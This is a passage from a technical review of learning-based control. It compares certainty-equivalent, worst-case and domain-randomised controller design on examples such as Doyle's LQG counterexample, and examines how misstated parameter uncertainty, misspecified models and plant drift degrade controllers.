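- The expected excess cost, ½ tr(HF⁻¹)/N, falls to 10 per cent of the optimum after about 370 experiments and to 1 per cent after about 3,700.
- The sufficient condition that Fujinami and colleagues prove for certainty equivalence requires about 6 × 10²³ experiments on this system.

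So certainty equivalence becomes safe here after a few hundred short experiments, and no existing theorem comes close to predicting that.

The stability-only design also ran on this system, and did nearly ten times better than the design that optimised the full bound. The ratio is similar in the scalar example when â = 1.01, where the excess costs are about 6 and 57 respectively. In both cases, most of the loss came from minimising a pessimistic bound on cost. Dean and colleagues leave open whether the advantage is specific to their test system.

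### The same system with domain randomisation

Fujinami and colleagues reused this system, added domain randomisation and ran 500 random seeds. For domain randomisation, they sampled models uniformly from the confidence ellipsoid and took 10,000 gradient steps. For worst-case design, they sampled 30 models from the same ellipsoid and solved a semidefinite program.

Domain randomisation and worst-case design both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As data accumulated, domain randomisation came to perform as well as certainty equivalence, while worst-case design converged more slowly. These results are the best available evidence for the conjecture that domain randomisation combines a short burn-in with the optimal rate, but three features of the experiment limit the conclusions we can draw from it.

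The first is that the results are given as the median and quartiles of the excess cost. A method can fail in almost a quarter of runs while all three values stay finite, so the plot would not show a failure rate like the 20 per cent that Dean and colleagues found. An engineer deciding whether to ignore the error cares mostly about failure rates between 0 and 25 per cent.

The worst-case design is also weaker than the one in the theorem. The system has 18 unknown parameters, and at 95 per cent confidence the ellipsoid extends 18.6 standard deviations in every direction. Among 30 samples, the largest error in any one direction is typically 8 or 9 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula that von Rohr and colleagues use, 30 samples give essentially no guarantee for a system of this size. The design may miss dangerous models, though it is still very cautious by ordinary statistical standards.

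The slower convergence is also hard to interpret. On this system the two leading terms in the table, d‖HF⁻¹‖ and tr(HF⁻¹), differ by a factor of about four. That would make the worst-case design's excess cost several times larger at every large N without changing the rate. A lag that grows with N would need another explanation, such as the sampling or an unfinished burn-in.

Domain randomisation did well despite a very wide sampling distribution. A uniform distribution over the 95 per cent confidence ellipsoid has about 17 times the variance of the posterior in every direction. A narrower distribution would probably have caught up with certainty equivalence sooner, though perhaps with more failures early on. Fujinami and colleagues suggest truncated normal distributions instead but did not test them.

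### A pendulum

In the same paper's second test, the controller must keep a pendulum upright without knowing its mass, length or gravitational constant. The data come from ten-step runs that start from the hanging position and apply random torques. The certainty-equivalent planner minimises the cost for the fitted model, and the domain-randomised planner minimises the average cost over 15 sampled models.

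Over 100 seeds, domain randomisation had a lower mean cost than certainty equivalence when data were scarce, and the two methods converged at the same rate. Fujinami and colleagues attribute the difference with scarce data to the effort penalty. With a poor estimate, certainty equivalence can underestimate the torque needed to stop the pendulum from falling. The domain-randomised planner chooses torques that keep all 15 sampled pendulums upright. The scalar example fails in the same way, because its gain is too weak.

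The matching rates, however, follow partly from the set-up. The sampled models lie in a sphere around the estimate with a radius of 2 divided by the number of runs, while estimation errors shrink only as one over the square root of that number. Between 4 and 100 runs, the radius becomes 25 times smaller and the typical error only 5 times smaller. With enough data, the sampled models are nearly identical to the fitted one, so domain randomisation becomes certainty equivalence by construction.

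The cost function also limits the penalty for failure to a flat 50 per step once the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees, whereas the cost of an unstable linear system grows without limit. The cap makes mean costs usable, but it also keeps the penalty for falling over moderate. With a higher penalty, the early advantage of domain randomisation would probably look larger.

### Average or worst case

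How average-case and worst-case design compare depends on the standard of success, as a simple estimation problem from He and colleagues shows. An unknown number θ between −1 and 1 is measured once, with noise variance 0.5. The table gives the mean squared error of four rules. The last two multiply the measurement by a constant, 0.4 to minimise the average error and 2/3 to minimise the worst error.

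| Rule | Average over all θ | At θ = 0 | At θ = −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the measurement unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always answer 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Multiply by 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Multiply by 2/3 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

No rule is best in every column. Using the measurement unchanged is the counterpart of certainty equivalence and the only rule that doesn't require knowing the range of θ. Both multipliers do better everywhere in that range. The rule with the best possible average, which is not a simple multiplier, reaches 0.196, and He and colleagues prove that no rule can go below 0.186. The bound produces the same waterbed effect here as in control.

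They looked for the same pattern in LQR with one state and one input. The values of a and b lay in a disc of radius 0.4 around (0.5, 0.5), the effort penalty was a tenth of the state penalty, and each controller had 20 samples. At every point of a grid over the disc, they ran 200 trials of four controllers:

- certainty equivalence
- a semidefinite program that works directly from the data, with a regularisation term that pulls it towards certainty equivalence
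- a Bayesian design with a variance penalty and a Gaussian prior centred on the disc
- an average-risk design that weights all systems in the disc equally

The average-risk design had the lowest average risk and came close to the lower bound over most of the disc. The Bayesian design beat it near the centre but did worse further out. Certainty equivalence stayed close to the bound for unbiased controllers over much of the disc.

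This is good evidence that the choice of prior moves cost from some systems to others, but weak evidence that the average is a better target than the worst case. None of the four controllers is a worst-case design. The average-risk design minimises the average that the comparison measures, over the same disc, so it was certain to do best on that measure, apart from approximations in the calculation. Every system in the disc is also stable without control, so the comparison cannot include instability caused by too weak a gain, the kind of failure behind the main argument for worst-case design.

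The study's quadratic loss stays finite when the closed loop is unstable, so it would also differ greatly from the true excess cost in a region with a above 1. Extending the grid past a = 1 and adding a worst-case controller would be a simple way to compare the two targets. The outcome would still depend on whether the study reported the average, the worst system in the region or the failure rate.

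### A chemical reactor with noisy sensors

In a comparison by Modares and colleagues, a regularised, data-based LQG design that W. Liu, Wang, Sun, Bullo and Chen published in 2024 failed to stabilise the system in 22 per cent of trials. That design adds a penalty with a weight α that the designer sets by hand, and whether the resulting controller is stable depends on α. The design of Modares and colleagues instead requires stability for every noise record within a probabilistic bound. Their refined version tightens the bound by discarding noise records that conflict with the data or with prior knowledge.

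The test system is a standard model of a chemical batch reactor with four states, two inputs and two noisy sensors. It is unstable without control, so a stabilising controller ran during data collection. The table shows the average cost over 30 trials. The best cost with the exact model is 0.230.

| Design | 100 samples | 400 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust design | 0.361 | 0.342 |
| Refined robust design | 0.275 | 0.253 |
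| Rival, α = 0.2 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Rival, α = 2 | 0.481 | 0.455 |

The 22 per cent figure is for the rival with α = 0.2, whose costs are averaged over only the trials it stabilised. This understates the rival's cost, because the excluded trials have infinite cost. The robust designs stabilised every trial.

The 22 per cent failure rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of trials out of 30, though it would fit 13 failures out of 60 if the figure combines both sample sizes. Modares and colleagues also state that the rival with α = 2 failed in every trial, yet they list costs for it. Thirty trials without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

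The methods also had different information. The prior for the robust designs was centred on the true system matrices, whereas a real engineer's prior would be centred somewhere else. The standard deviation for each entry was 30 per cent of its true value, so entries that are truly zero were treated as known. The competing method also had an advantage, because it assumes access to the full state during data collection.

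A second test of the refined design varied the confidence level, with 100 trials at each setting. At 80 per cent confidence, the design stabilised the system in 89 per cent of trials with 30 samples and 96 per cent with 200. At 95 per cent confidence, it stabilised the system in every trial at every sample size. The guarantee was therefore conservative in this test, but lowering the confidence level did lead to failures.

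Quadrupling the data cut the refined design's excess cost by about half, from 0.045 to 0.023, whereas a 1/N rate would have cut it to a quarter. Modares and colleagues say that measurement noise forces an additional margin into the design and may leave a gap that never closes. Two sample sizes and 30 trials are too few to measure a rate, but the pattern fits the common criticism that robust designs continue to sacrifice performance for caution after the data have made that caution unnecessary.

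Neither method in the experiment is certainty equivalence, so the experiment does not show whether ignoring the error is safe. It does show that a design with a hand-tuned penalty can have nearly as low an average cost as a robust one and still fail often. Raising α from 0.2 to 2 worsened both cost and stability, so stronger regularisation is not a substitute for a stability requirement.

### What would settle the dispute

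No theorem yet gives a lower bound on the leading term for worst-case design. As argued earlier, the gap that Fujinami and colleagues conjecture depends on which worst case the designer minimises, and the scalar example illustrates this numerically. The table compares the extra cost of each worst-case design on the real system when the estimate is exactly right with the expected excess cost that estimation error causes in certainty equivalence.

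| Experiments | Worst-case cost design | Worst-case excess cost design | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.4 | 0.65 | 4.0 |
| 48 | 2.9 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

When the data quadruple, the performance loss from using the worst-case cost design falls at about the same rate as the estimation error, while the loss from using the worst-case excess cost design falls by a factor of more than ten. If this pattern holds for several parameters, the excess-cost design would protect against failure when data are scarce and lose almost no performance when they are plentiful.

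Domain randomisation still lacks a burn-in bound smaller than the one for certainty equivalence. The difficulty, described earlier, is that the cost could be very high near the real system. The known way to rule this out is to assume that one model's best gain works for the whole set, but the resulting proof follows the worst-case argument and has the same larger leading term. A proof of the smaller bound would have to use the fact that the average includes models close to the real system, so a very high cost there raises the average too.

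Better experiments could help before either proof is found. The comparison of all three methods on an unstable linear system uses one three-state example, and the other tests use a one-state system, a two-state pendulum and a four-state reactor. All are simulations in which the fitted model has the right form. A more informative study would draw many unstable systems at random, solve the worst-case problem accurately for small ones, and report the failure rate at each amount of data alongside the control cost of the successful runs. It would also need more trials, because measuring a failure rate of 1 per cent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs per setting, and showing that a rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

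## Systems on which small parameter errors are costly

With enough data, the expected excess cost of certainty equivalence is ½ tr(HF⁻¹)/N, where H is the sensitivity matrix, F is the Fisher information from one experiment, and N is the number of experiments. The 1/N rate is the same for every system, but the constant ½ tr(HF⁻¹) can be arbitrarily large. The comparisons in the previous section are weak evidence about systems with large constants, because their main test system has one input for every state and all its states are measured, which makes it one of the easier kinds to learn.

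For a single unknown parameter, the constant is H/(2F), where H is the sensitivity and F is the information, so it is large when H is high or F is low. Sensitivity is high when the input is weak, when the closed loop damps disturbances slowly, when an input error grows as it travels through the system, or when the controller has to infer states it cannot measure. Information is low when the inputs in the experiment are small or when the parameter has little effect on the sensor readings.

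### Weak inputs and slow loops

In the earlier one-state example with a = 1 − g and b = g, learning becomes arbitrarily hard as g shrinks. If the noise variance and both cost weights are 1 and only b is unknown, the optimal cost grows as 0.41/g, while H grows as 0.06/g³. With random inputs of variance 1, reducing the expected excess cost to 1 per cent of the optimum takes about 600 steps at g = 0.1, 70,000 at g = 0.01 and 7 million at g = 0.001.

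The lower bounds that He and colleagues computed for one-state systems also rise steeply where b is small and a is close to 1. They attribute the rise to falling information, but in their own approximation the information about b depends only on the input energy, and the information about a increases as a approaches 1. The rise must therefore come mainly from the sensitivity to parameter errors.

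This difficulty is relatively mild. After 70,000 steps at g = 0.01, the standard deviation of the estimate is still 38 per cent of b, so the designer needs only a rough estimate of the input's strength. Many steps are needed because inputs of variance 1 are small for an actuator this weak. Inputs ten times larger would cut the number of steps by a factor of 100, if the plant can tolerate them.

### Long chains of states

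A large number of states does not by itself make a system hard to learn. In their 2023 paper on LQR, Lee and colleagues show that if quantities such as the Riccati solution stay bounded as the system grows, their lower bound on the excess cost is proportional to nm, the number of entries in the gain. But those quantities need not stay bounded. The paper gives an example with one input and n states in a chain:

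xᵢ₊ = ρxᵢ + 2xᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ for the first n − 1 states
xₙ₊ = ρxₙ + u + wₙ

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, so the system is stable without control. The cost weights and the noise variances are all 1. For n of at least 3 and large N, no method can guarantee a worst-case excess cost near this system below

ρ² · 4^(n−2) / (256 σᵤ² N T)

where σᵤ² is the variance of the exploratory inputs and T the length of each experiment. Going from three states to ten multiplies this bound by about 16,000.

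If the controller makes an error of 1 in the last state, the state before it is off by 2 one step later, the next by 4, and so on until the first state is off by 2^(n−1). A later correction moves along the chain behind the error and never reaches it. The squared errors therefore add at least (4ⁿ − 1)/3 to the control cost, which is about 350,000 for ten states. The information about b does not grow with n, because it depends only on the input energy.

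Random disturbances travel down the chain in the same way, so the optimal cost also grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ. Relative to the optimal cost, the proven bound does not grow with n, and with σᵤ = 1 it is below 0.1 per cent divided by the number of recorded steps. The constants in the proof are loose. The true relative loss probably does grow with n, because the optimal inputs become larger as the chain lengthens and an error in b̂ scales all of them, but the proposition alone does not establish this.

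The relevant measure of difficulty is the controllability index, roughly the number of steps an input needs to reach the most distant state. In this chain it is n. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) shows that the data needed to identify a system grow only polynomially with its size if the index stays small. If the index grows in proportion to n, the data needed can grow exponentially, though some systems with long chains remain easy to identify. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) proves exponential lower bounds for finding a stabilising gain and for keeping regret low while learning online. It also proves that the difficulty is at most exponential in the index for systems that stay a fixed distance away from being uncontrollable.

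### Doyle's example

Hidden states can make a small system just as hard. When the controller measures the full state, continuous-time LQR guarantees that the loop remains stable for any actuator strength above half the value the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows by counterexample that LQG, which adds a Kalman filter to estimate the state, has no guaranteed margin.

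"Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators" (Doyle, 1978) describes a system with two states that each grow on their own. The input pushes the second state, which feeds the first, and a noisy sensor reads only the first. Let the state weight in the cost and the disturbance intensity both equal q, and let the input weight and sensor noise intensity equal 1. The controller gain and the filter gain are both f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than modelled by more than a fraction 1/f². At q = 1000 this fraction is 0.09 per cent, and it shrinks towards zero as q grows.

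The controller and the filter are each optimal for the nominal model. The combination fails because the filter predicts the next state from the model's estimate of the applied input. If the actuator is slightly stronger than modeled, the prediction is wrong, the controller acts on it, and each error affects the next.

### Doyle's example as a learning problem

A small margin matters to a designer who knows the system only if the system changes. A designer who estimates the system from data always has some error in the actuator's strength, so the margin becomes a requirement on the data. Lee and colleagues work this out in their 2026 paper for a discrete-time variant:

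x₁₊ = 2x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂₊ = 2x₂ + bu + w

The same disturbance w, with variance 1, enters both states. The sensor measures x₁ with noise of variance σ. The cost of each step is (x₁ + x₂)² + σu², and the true value of b is 1.

When σ is small, control effort is barely penalized, so the best controller pushes x₁ + x₂ to zero at every step. But if x₂ = −x₁, the next x₁ is 2x₁ − x₁ = x₁, so the two states can stay far from zero without a state penalty. The small penalty on effort makes them decay slowly, by a factor of about 1 − √σ per step. The filter is a mirror image of the controller, and its estimation error decays by the same factor.

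If the estimate of b is exact, the two slow decays do not interact, but an error δ in b couples them. Because they have the same rate, the coupling moves the slowest eigenvalue of the closed loop by about √(8δ), which is far more than δ when δ is small. The loop becomes unstable when √(8δ) reaches √σ, which happens when the actuator is stronger than estimated by a fraction σ/8. The coupling also makes a disturbance k steps old contribute in proportion to k(1 − √σ)ᵏ instead of (1 − √σ)ᵏ. Summing the squares gives a sensitivity of order σ^(−3/2), compared with σ^(−1/2) for the controller or filter alone.

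Lee and colleagues also compute the sensitivity when the controller measures both states, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Both states measured | One noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity H for small σ | 9σ^(−1/2) | 2048σ^(−3/2) |
| Destabilising error in b for small σ | √σ | σ/8 |
| Destabilising error in b at σ = 0.01 | 9.9% | 0.095% |

Under a fixed stabilising controller, the information about b approaches a constant as σ goes to zero, so the lower bound on the excess cost grows as 1/(Nσ^(3/2)), while the optimal cost approaches 29. A more accurate sensor makes this system harder to learn, because the optimal controller relies on the sensor more and leaves less room for error.

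Lee and colleagues call the example contrived and name no physical system that it describes, but they point out that plants with a high gain in some directions and a low gain in others show similar sensitivities. The plant also need not be unstable for H to grow this way. A variant that is stable without control has H ≈ 2.53σ^(−3/2), with the same exponent and a coefficient about 800 times smaller.

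### Outputs that first move the wrong way

Some systems respond to a push by moving away from where they will end up. Control engineers call them non-minimum-phase systems. Lee and colleagues analyse one in which x₂ acts like a velocity and x₁ like a position:

x₁₊ = x₁ + x₂ + w₁
x₂₊ = θx₁ + x₂ + u + w₂
y = x₂ − ξx₁ + v

The unknown parameter θ, whose true value is 0, describes how position affects velocity, and ξ is a small positive number. A constant push raises the velocity at once, so the reading y rises. As the position grows, it eventually pulls the reading down. With ξ = 0.1 and a push of 1, the reading rises for about ten steps, returns to zero after 21, and keeps falling.

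The sensor reveals less about the position as ξ decreases. When the experiment uses the optimal controller, the sensitivity H grows at least as fast as ξ⁻⁷ and the information grows at most as fast as ξ⁻³. Halving ξ therefore multiplies H by at least 128 and the information by at most 8, so the lower bound on excess cost rises by a factor of at least 16.

Part of this increase is expected, because at ξ = 0 the sensor no longer measures position and even the optimal cost is infinite. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the bound by the optimal cost, which grows as ξ⁻³, and the ratio still grows as 1/ξ. For any fixed amount of data, the extra cost from learning exceeds the optimal cost when ξ is small enough, although the bound holds only above a minimum amount of data, which may itself grow as ξ shrinks.

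### Choosing the sensor

The sensitivity and the information both depend on the plant's hardware, which the designer can sometimes change. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a sensor that reads y = x₁ + s·x₂ + v, where the designer chooses s. The states follow

x₁₊ = θx₁ + x₂ + w₁
x₂₊ = x₂ + u + w₂

with θ unknown and truly equal to 1. A larger s gives the controller an earlier warning, because x₂ changes one step before x₁ does. Between s = 0 and s = 3, with unit weights and independent unit noises, the optimal cost and the sensitivity both fall as s rises. But θ acts only through x₁, and a larger s makes x₁ a smaller part of the reading, so the information about θ falls too.

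The designer can choose s to minimise the sum of the optimal cost and the learning cost tr(HF⁻¹)/N. The best s rises with N, moving from a sensor that is better for identification to one that is better for control. Finding it exactly requires the true θ, which the experiment is meant to estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest using the worst value in a plausible range and do not take the problem further.

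The trade-off can disappear if s is too large. In a related case where the same disturbance enters both states, as s grows, the optimal cost approaches 28, the sensitivity grows as 86s, and the information per step falls as 18.6/s². The learning cost then rises as s³ with no gain in control. Adding input noise with a standard deviation of 100 during the experiment raises the information about a thousandfold, but the information still falls as 1/s².

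Extra actuators can help in a similar way. In a ten-state chain, adding a second input at the fifth state reduces the controllability index from 10 to 5. The second input could cancel an error when it has grown to 16, instead of letting it reach 512. If the hardware is fixed, the designer can still change the objective. In the variant of Doyle's example, designing as if the sensor were noisier than it is makes the controller less aggressive and adds some margin, but permanently raises the control cost.

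### What this means for the choice of method

Defenders of certainty equivalence can point out that the lower bounds apply to every method once N is large enough. If a system has a constant of a million, no method can reduce it to a thousand using the same data. Large constants are therefore a reason to run better experiments or change the plant, not to favour one design method over another.

The comparison can be very different before N is large enough, as in the variant of Doyle's example. At σ = 0.01, the certainty-equivalent controller has a stability margin of three standard deviations of b̂ only once that standard deviation falls to about 0.03 per cent. By then the expected excess cost is less than 1 per cent of the optimum. Nearly all the data are needed to make the loop stable, and the constant in the 1/N rate hardly matters. As σ shrinks, the data needed for stability grow as 1/σ²,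 faster than that constant.

A robust controller can do much better in this phase. The most robust linear controller that acts on past measurements can stabilise a range of b whose largest value is about 11 per cent above its smallest. For three standard deviations on each side of the estimate to fit in that range, the standard deviation must be about 1.8 per cent, which takes roughly 3,000 times less data than certainty equivalence needs. The practical saving is smaller, because a controller at this limit would perform very badly. No fixed linear controller can cover a wider range, because both states double at every step and their effects reach the controller late. If the uncertainty in b is wider than this, only more data or a different plant will help.

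As described earlier, the lower bounds are local, cover only linear controllers that stay fixed after deployment, and take the recording as given. A controller that keeps learning can improve on its first design, but the exponential lower bounds on regret show that it cannot avoid the difficulty of long chains. A large constant may also come from a poor experiment on an ordinary system, because F depends on the inputs.

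The examples also don't show how often such systems occur in practice, because their designers built them to be hard. An engineer can check a particular plant using the explicit formulas for H and F, which Lee and colleagues have published code to evaluate. The check uses the fitted parameters, so its accuracy depends on how accurate the fit is. A large value is still a useful warning, but a small one is less reassuring if the data are poor, because H can change quickly between the estimate and the true system. Repeating the calculation for several models drawn from the posterior would show whether it does.

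## When the stated uncertainty is wrong

Confidence ellipsoids, posterior samples and the forecast ½ tr(HΣ) all rely on the parameter covariance Σ. Its formula assumes independent noise of known size, exact state measurements, a linear system and constant parameters. Certainty equivalence, worst-case design and average-case design usually share these assumptions, so all three can fail at once when the assumptions are wrong.

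The covariance Σ can misstate the uncertainty in the fitted parameters if the recording is too short for the formula to be accurate, the noise is correlated with the recorded states, the model class excludes the true system, or the system changes after the experiment. Collecting more data fixes only the first problem. In the other three cases, the estimate can converge to a wrong value while Σ shrinks to zero.

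### Too few samples

The formula for Σ contains the noise covariance W, which an engineer usually has to estimate from the residuals, the errors left after the fit. With ten independent transitions and six parameters per row, the fit absorbs much of the noise. If the engineer divides the sum of squared residuals by ten, the estimated noise variance averages only 40 per cent of the true variance, and a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true parameter 72 per cent of the time. Dividing by four, the remaining degrees of freedom, raises this to 88 per cent. Also replacing the factor 1.96 with 2.78, from Student's t distribution, gives the full 95 per cent. With 60 transitions, even dividing by the number of transitions and keeping 1.96 gives 93 per cent coverage.

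The bootstrap described earlier also accounts for the dependence between successive states in one recording. Dean and colleagues set their bounds at the 95th percentile of 2,000 simulated errors, and the bounds were about twice the true errors. That ratio does not by itself show that the bounds were too cautious, because an exact 95 per cent bound on a single normal error is 2.9 times the median absolute error. That multiple should be smaller for the norm of a whole matrix, which varies relatively less between experiments.

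Coverage, the fraction of experiments in which the bound holds, is a better test. They estimated it from 2,000 trials on two types of randomly generated systems, one with three states and one input, and a slightly unstable one with six states and two inputs. They judged the bootstrap bounds to be a good approximation.

These checks used linear systems with independent Gaussian noise of known variance. The bootstrap simulates data from the fitted model, so it repeats any false assumption in that model and can't detect the problems below.

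### Noise that is correlated with the recorded states

Take the scalar example with a = 1.05 and b = 1 known. Suppose the data come from a plant running under its optimal gain, but the sensor adds noise of variance 0.5, about a twentieth of the variance of the state. The same sensor error now appears in the recorded state and in the equation's noise term. With plentiful data, least squares converges to

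a × (state variance) / (state variance + sensor variance) = 0.996

The reported standard deviation, about 0.46/√N after N transitions, still shrinks to zero as N grows. The table shows the results if the estimate equals this limit. The worst-case cost design uses the upper end of the 95 per cent interval.

| Transitions | Reported interval for a | Loop with certainty equivalence | Loop with worst-case design |
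|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.907 to 1.085 | 1.023 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.968 to 1.024 | 1.023 | 0.987 |
| 10,000 | 0.987 to 1.005 | 1.023 | 1.014 |

Certainty equivalence leaves the real system unstable in every row. Worst-case design stabilises it with 100 or 1,000 transitions but not with 10,000, because the extra data remove the caution that was compensating for the bias. Average-case design over the same posterior has the same weakness.

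It is common to use noisy readings in place of the true states. Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026) do so for a simulated reactor in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, and let the fitted noise variance absorb the extra error. This widens the interval but leaves its centre biased. The previous-measurement method that Modares uses, described earlier, removes the bias.

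Disturbances that are correlated over time bias the estimate even when the sensor is perfect, because the recorded state is then correlated with the current disturbance. In the same example, a correlation of −0.3 between successive disturbances lowers the estimate to 1.004, which makes the resulting gain too weak. A correlation of +0.5 raises the estimate to 1.087, which only wastes control effort.

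Data recorded under exactly u = Kx cannot separate A from B. With ordinary least squares the problem is visible, because there is no unique solution. Ridge regularisation makes it harder to notice by giving a unique solution, but the reported variance in any unexplored direction is the prior variance.

### A model class that leaves out the truth

If the model class excludes the true system, maximum likelihood converges to the best model in the class. Lee and colleagues work this out for the variant of Doyle's example, in which the input acts on both states. The designer estimates the input's effect on the first state but fixes its effect on the second at 1 + ε, when the true value is 1. The estimated parameter converges to its true value and its variance goes to zero, but the excess cost stays at about ½ε²H, where H is about six million when σ = 0.01. By this approximation, an error of 0.05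 per cent in the fixed entry adds about 0.8 to an optimal cost of about 52, and an error of about 0.1 per cent can make the loop unstable.

Nonlinearity has a similar effect, and stronger excitation can make it worse. Suppose the true system is

x₊ = 1.05x − 0.005x³ + u + w

with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and the designer fits a linear model with b = 1 known. If the recorded states are roughly normal with standard deviation s, the fitted slope converges to 1.05 − 0.015s². Mild excitation with s = 1 gives 1.035, and the resulting gain stabilises the system near the target. Strong excitation with s = 2 gives 0.99 and a smaller standard error. The gain from that model is −0.023, so near the target the state grows by 2.7 per cent a step until the cubic term stops it, around 2.3 or −2.3.

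A Bayesian treatment does not automatically fix this. In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior covariance of the parameters depends on the prior, the noise variance and the recorded inputs, but not on the measured outcomes, so a poor fit cannot widen it unless the engineer re-estimates the noise variance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car that learns a wavy terrain profile from noisy height readings, with a gap in the data. A model built from the right periodic functions predicts the terrain accurately across the gap, but with the wrong functions the prediction is biased and the uncertainty band is too narrow.

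Fujinami and colleagues' theorem on domain randomisation assumes that the sampled set contains the true system. They leave the misspecified case open, although they call robustness to misspecification a key explanation for the method's success in robotics.

Designing for a wide range of parameters protects against effects that resemble a parameter change. For example, randomising the slope between 0.9 and 1.1 would cover the cubic system near its target. A wide range may not protect against a delay. The gain of −1.245 from an earlier section stabilises every a between 0.3 and 1.8, but when a = 1.05 and the input arrives one step late, it makes the state grow by about 12 per cent a step. The ordinary optimal gain of −0.106 keeps the system stable under the same delay.

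The small-gain test detects this if the designer includes the delay as a model error. The test requires the amplification around the loop to stay below 1, and it is 0.11 for the weak gain and 3.1 for the strong one. Protecting against parameter errors can therefore reduce protection against dynamics that the model omits.

### A system that changes after the experiment

Least squares gives old and new data equal weight. Suppose an engineer has 10,000 transitions from a plant with a = 1.00 running under its optimal gain, and the estimate of a has a standard deviation of 0.0025. Then wear raises a to 1.05, and the loop becomes slowly unstable under the old gain.

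If the engineer pools all the data, the estimate has to rise from 1.00 to about 1.016 before the redesigned gain is strong enough. With the old gain still running, this takes roughly 115 steps, and the standard deviation of the state grows from 4 to 56 in that time. Keeping only the information from the last 100 old transitions shortens the wait to about 21 steps and reduces the final standard deviation to about 8, but it makes the estimate ten times less precise while nothing is changing.

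Some methods cannot discard what they inferred from old data. In Modares's method, the sets of plausible models stay nested, so a model that the old data excluded can never return. The controller in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) updates its model during operation and also intersects successive uncertainty sets to keep the prediction error bound from growing. The intersection is sound under the paper's assumption that the unknown function is fixed. If the plant changes, the intersection could exclude the true function.

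### Predicting many steps with a learned nonlinear model

When linear models are too crude, engineers often use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. They choose a kernel, which specifies how similar the function's outputs at two points should be, and condition on the data. This gives a mean prediction and a variance at every state and control input. Model predictive control then uses the model to plan several steps ahead, applies the first control input, measures the state and plans again.

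The one-step prediction is Gaussian, but the second-step prediction is not, because it passes an uncertain state through a nonlinear function. In the cubic example, runs that start at the target end up near 2.3 or −2.3. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance peaks at zero, where few runs end. Schoellig and colleagues list the usual approximations, such as linearising the model around the mean or matching the mean and variance at each step.

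Tan and colleagues linearise the mean prediction, so their predicted variance at the next step is the current variance multiplied by the squared slope, plus the model's own variance. Like the fresh-noise designs described earlier, this treats the model error as independent at each step, although the real error is nearly the same at neighbouring states. Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the one-step model error has a standard deviation of 0.1. After 20 steps, the predicted standard deviation is 0.23 if the errors are independent and 0.88 if the same error recurs at every step. Frequent replanning limits the effect of this underestimate, because each new plan starts from a new measurement.

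Ensembles of neural networks can avoid the independence assumption. The engineer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and treats their disagreement as model uncertainty. If the planner uses the same network throughout each simulated trajectory, that network's errors persist as real ones do. But agreement between networks is weak evidence of accuracy, since they share the data and often the architecture. For example, several linear models fitted to random halves of the strongly excited cubic data would all agree on a slope near 0.99. Schoellig and colleagues call reliable uncertainty estimation for neural networks a non-trivial problem.

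Robust methods replace the distribution with a tube, a region around the planned trajectory that should contain the real one. Dubied and colleagues point out that tubes made of balls or boxes can grow exponentially even for a stable linear system. For example, the matrix [0.5 2; 0 0.5] from an earlier section is stable because its eigenvalues are 0.5, but it can lengthen a vector by a factor of 2.1 in one step. A ball that grows by this factor each step becomes 1,800 times larger after ten steps, while any starting error has shrunk to at most 4 per cent of its original size.

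Their solution is a contraction metric, which measures distance so that any two trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate under a suitable feedback rule. The tube then needs only one extra variable, its radius, which grows with model error and shrinks with contraction. With a probability the user chooses, the real system satisfies its constraints at all times and converges to its target.

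The guarantee requires a known bound on the unknown function's norm, which measures its size and roughness under the chosen kernel. Dubied and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to obtain a rigorous bound that isn't overly cautious, and suggest estimating the norm from data and adding a margin. For some nonlinear systems, their design conditions have no solution. They tested the method on a simulated drone flying near the ground, where the airflow is hard to model.

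### How an optimiser exploits model errors

An optimiser picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose 100 plans all have a true cost of 10, and each prediction has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The lowest predicted cost is then about 7.5 on average. With 10,000 plans it is about 6.1, so searching more plans makes the chosen plan's predicted cost less accurate.

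The true cost of the chosen plan rises when some plans are less familiar than others. Suppose there are also 100 unfamiliar plans, each with a true cost of 12 and a prediction error of 2, while the error for the familiar plans is only 0.1. The lowest predicted cost is 9.75 among the familiar plans and 7.0 among the unfamiliar ones, so the optimiser picks a plan that actually costs 12.

Adding κ times the predicted standard deviation to each plan's predicted cost discourages the optimiser from choosing plans whose cost is uncertain. With κ = 2, a familiar plan scores 9.95 and an unfamiliar one 11.0, so the optimiser chooses the familiar plan. If the predicted standard deviations are half the true ones, the scores become 9.85 and 9.0, and the optimiser chooses the unfamiliar plan.

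One direct data-driven method for LQR, which searches for weights on the recorded transitions instead of fitting a model, shows how completely an optimiser can exploit noise. Zeng, Bako and Ozay (2024), in *Noise Sensitivity of the Semidefinite Programs for Direct Data-Driven LQR*, prove that its basic version returns a gain of exactly zero, with probability one, if the data contain any noise and enough transitions. Five transitions are enough for one state and one input, and 27 for three of each.

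Any weighted sum of noise-free transitions obeys the system equation, but with noise the program can find weights for which the weighted current states sum to 1 and the weighted inputs and next states each sum to 0. It then predicts that the system returns to its target in one step with no control input. In the scalar example, the predicted cost is 1, although the lowest achievable cost is 112 and a zero gain leaves the system unstable.

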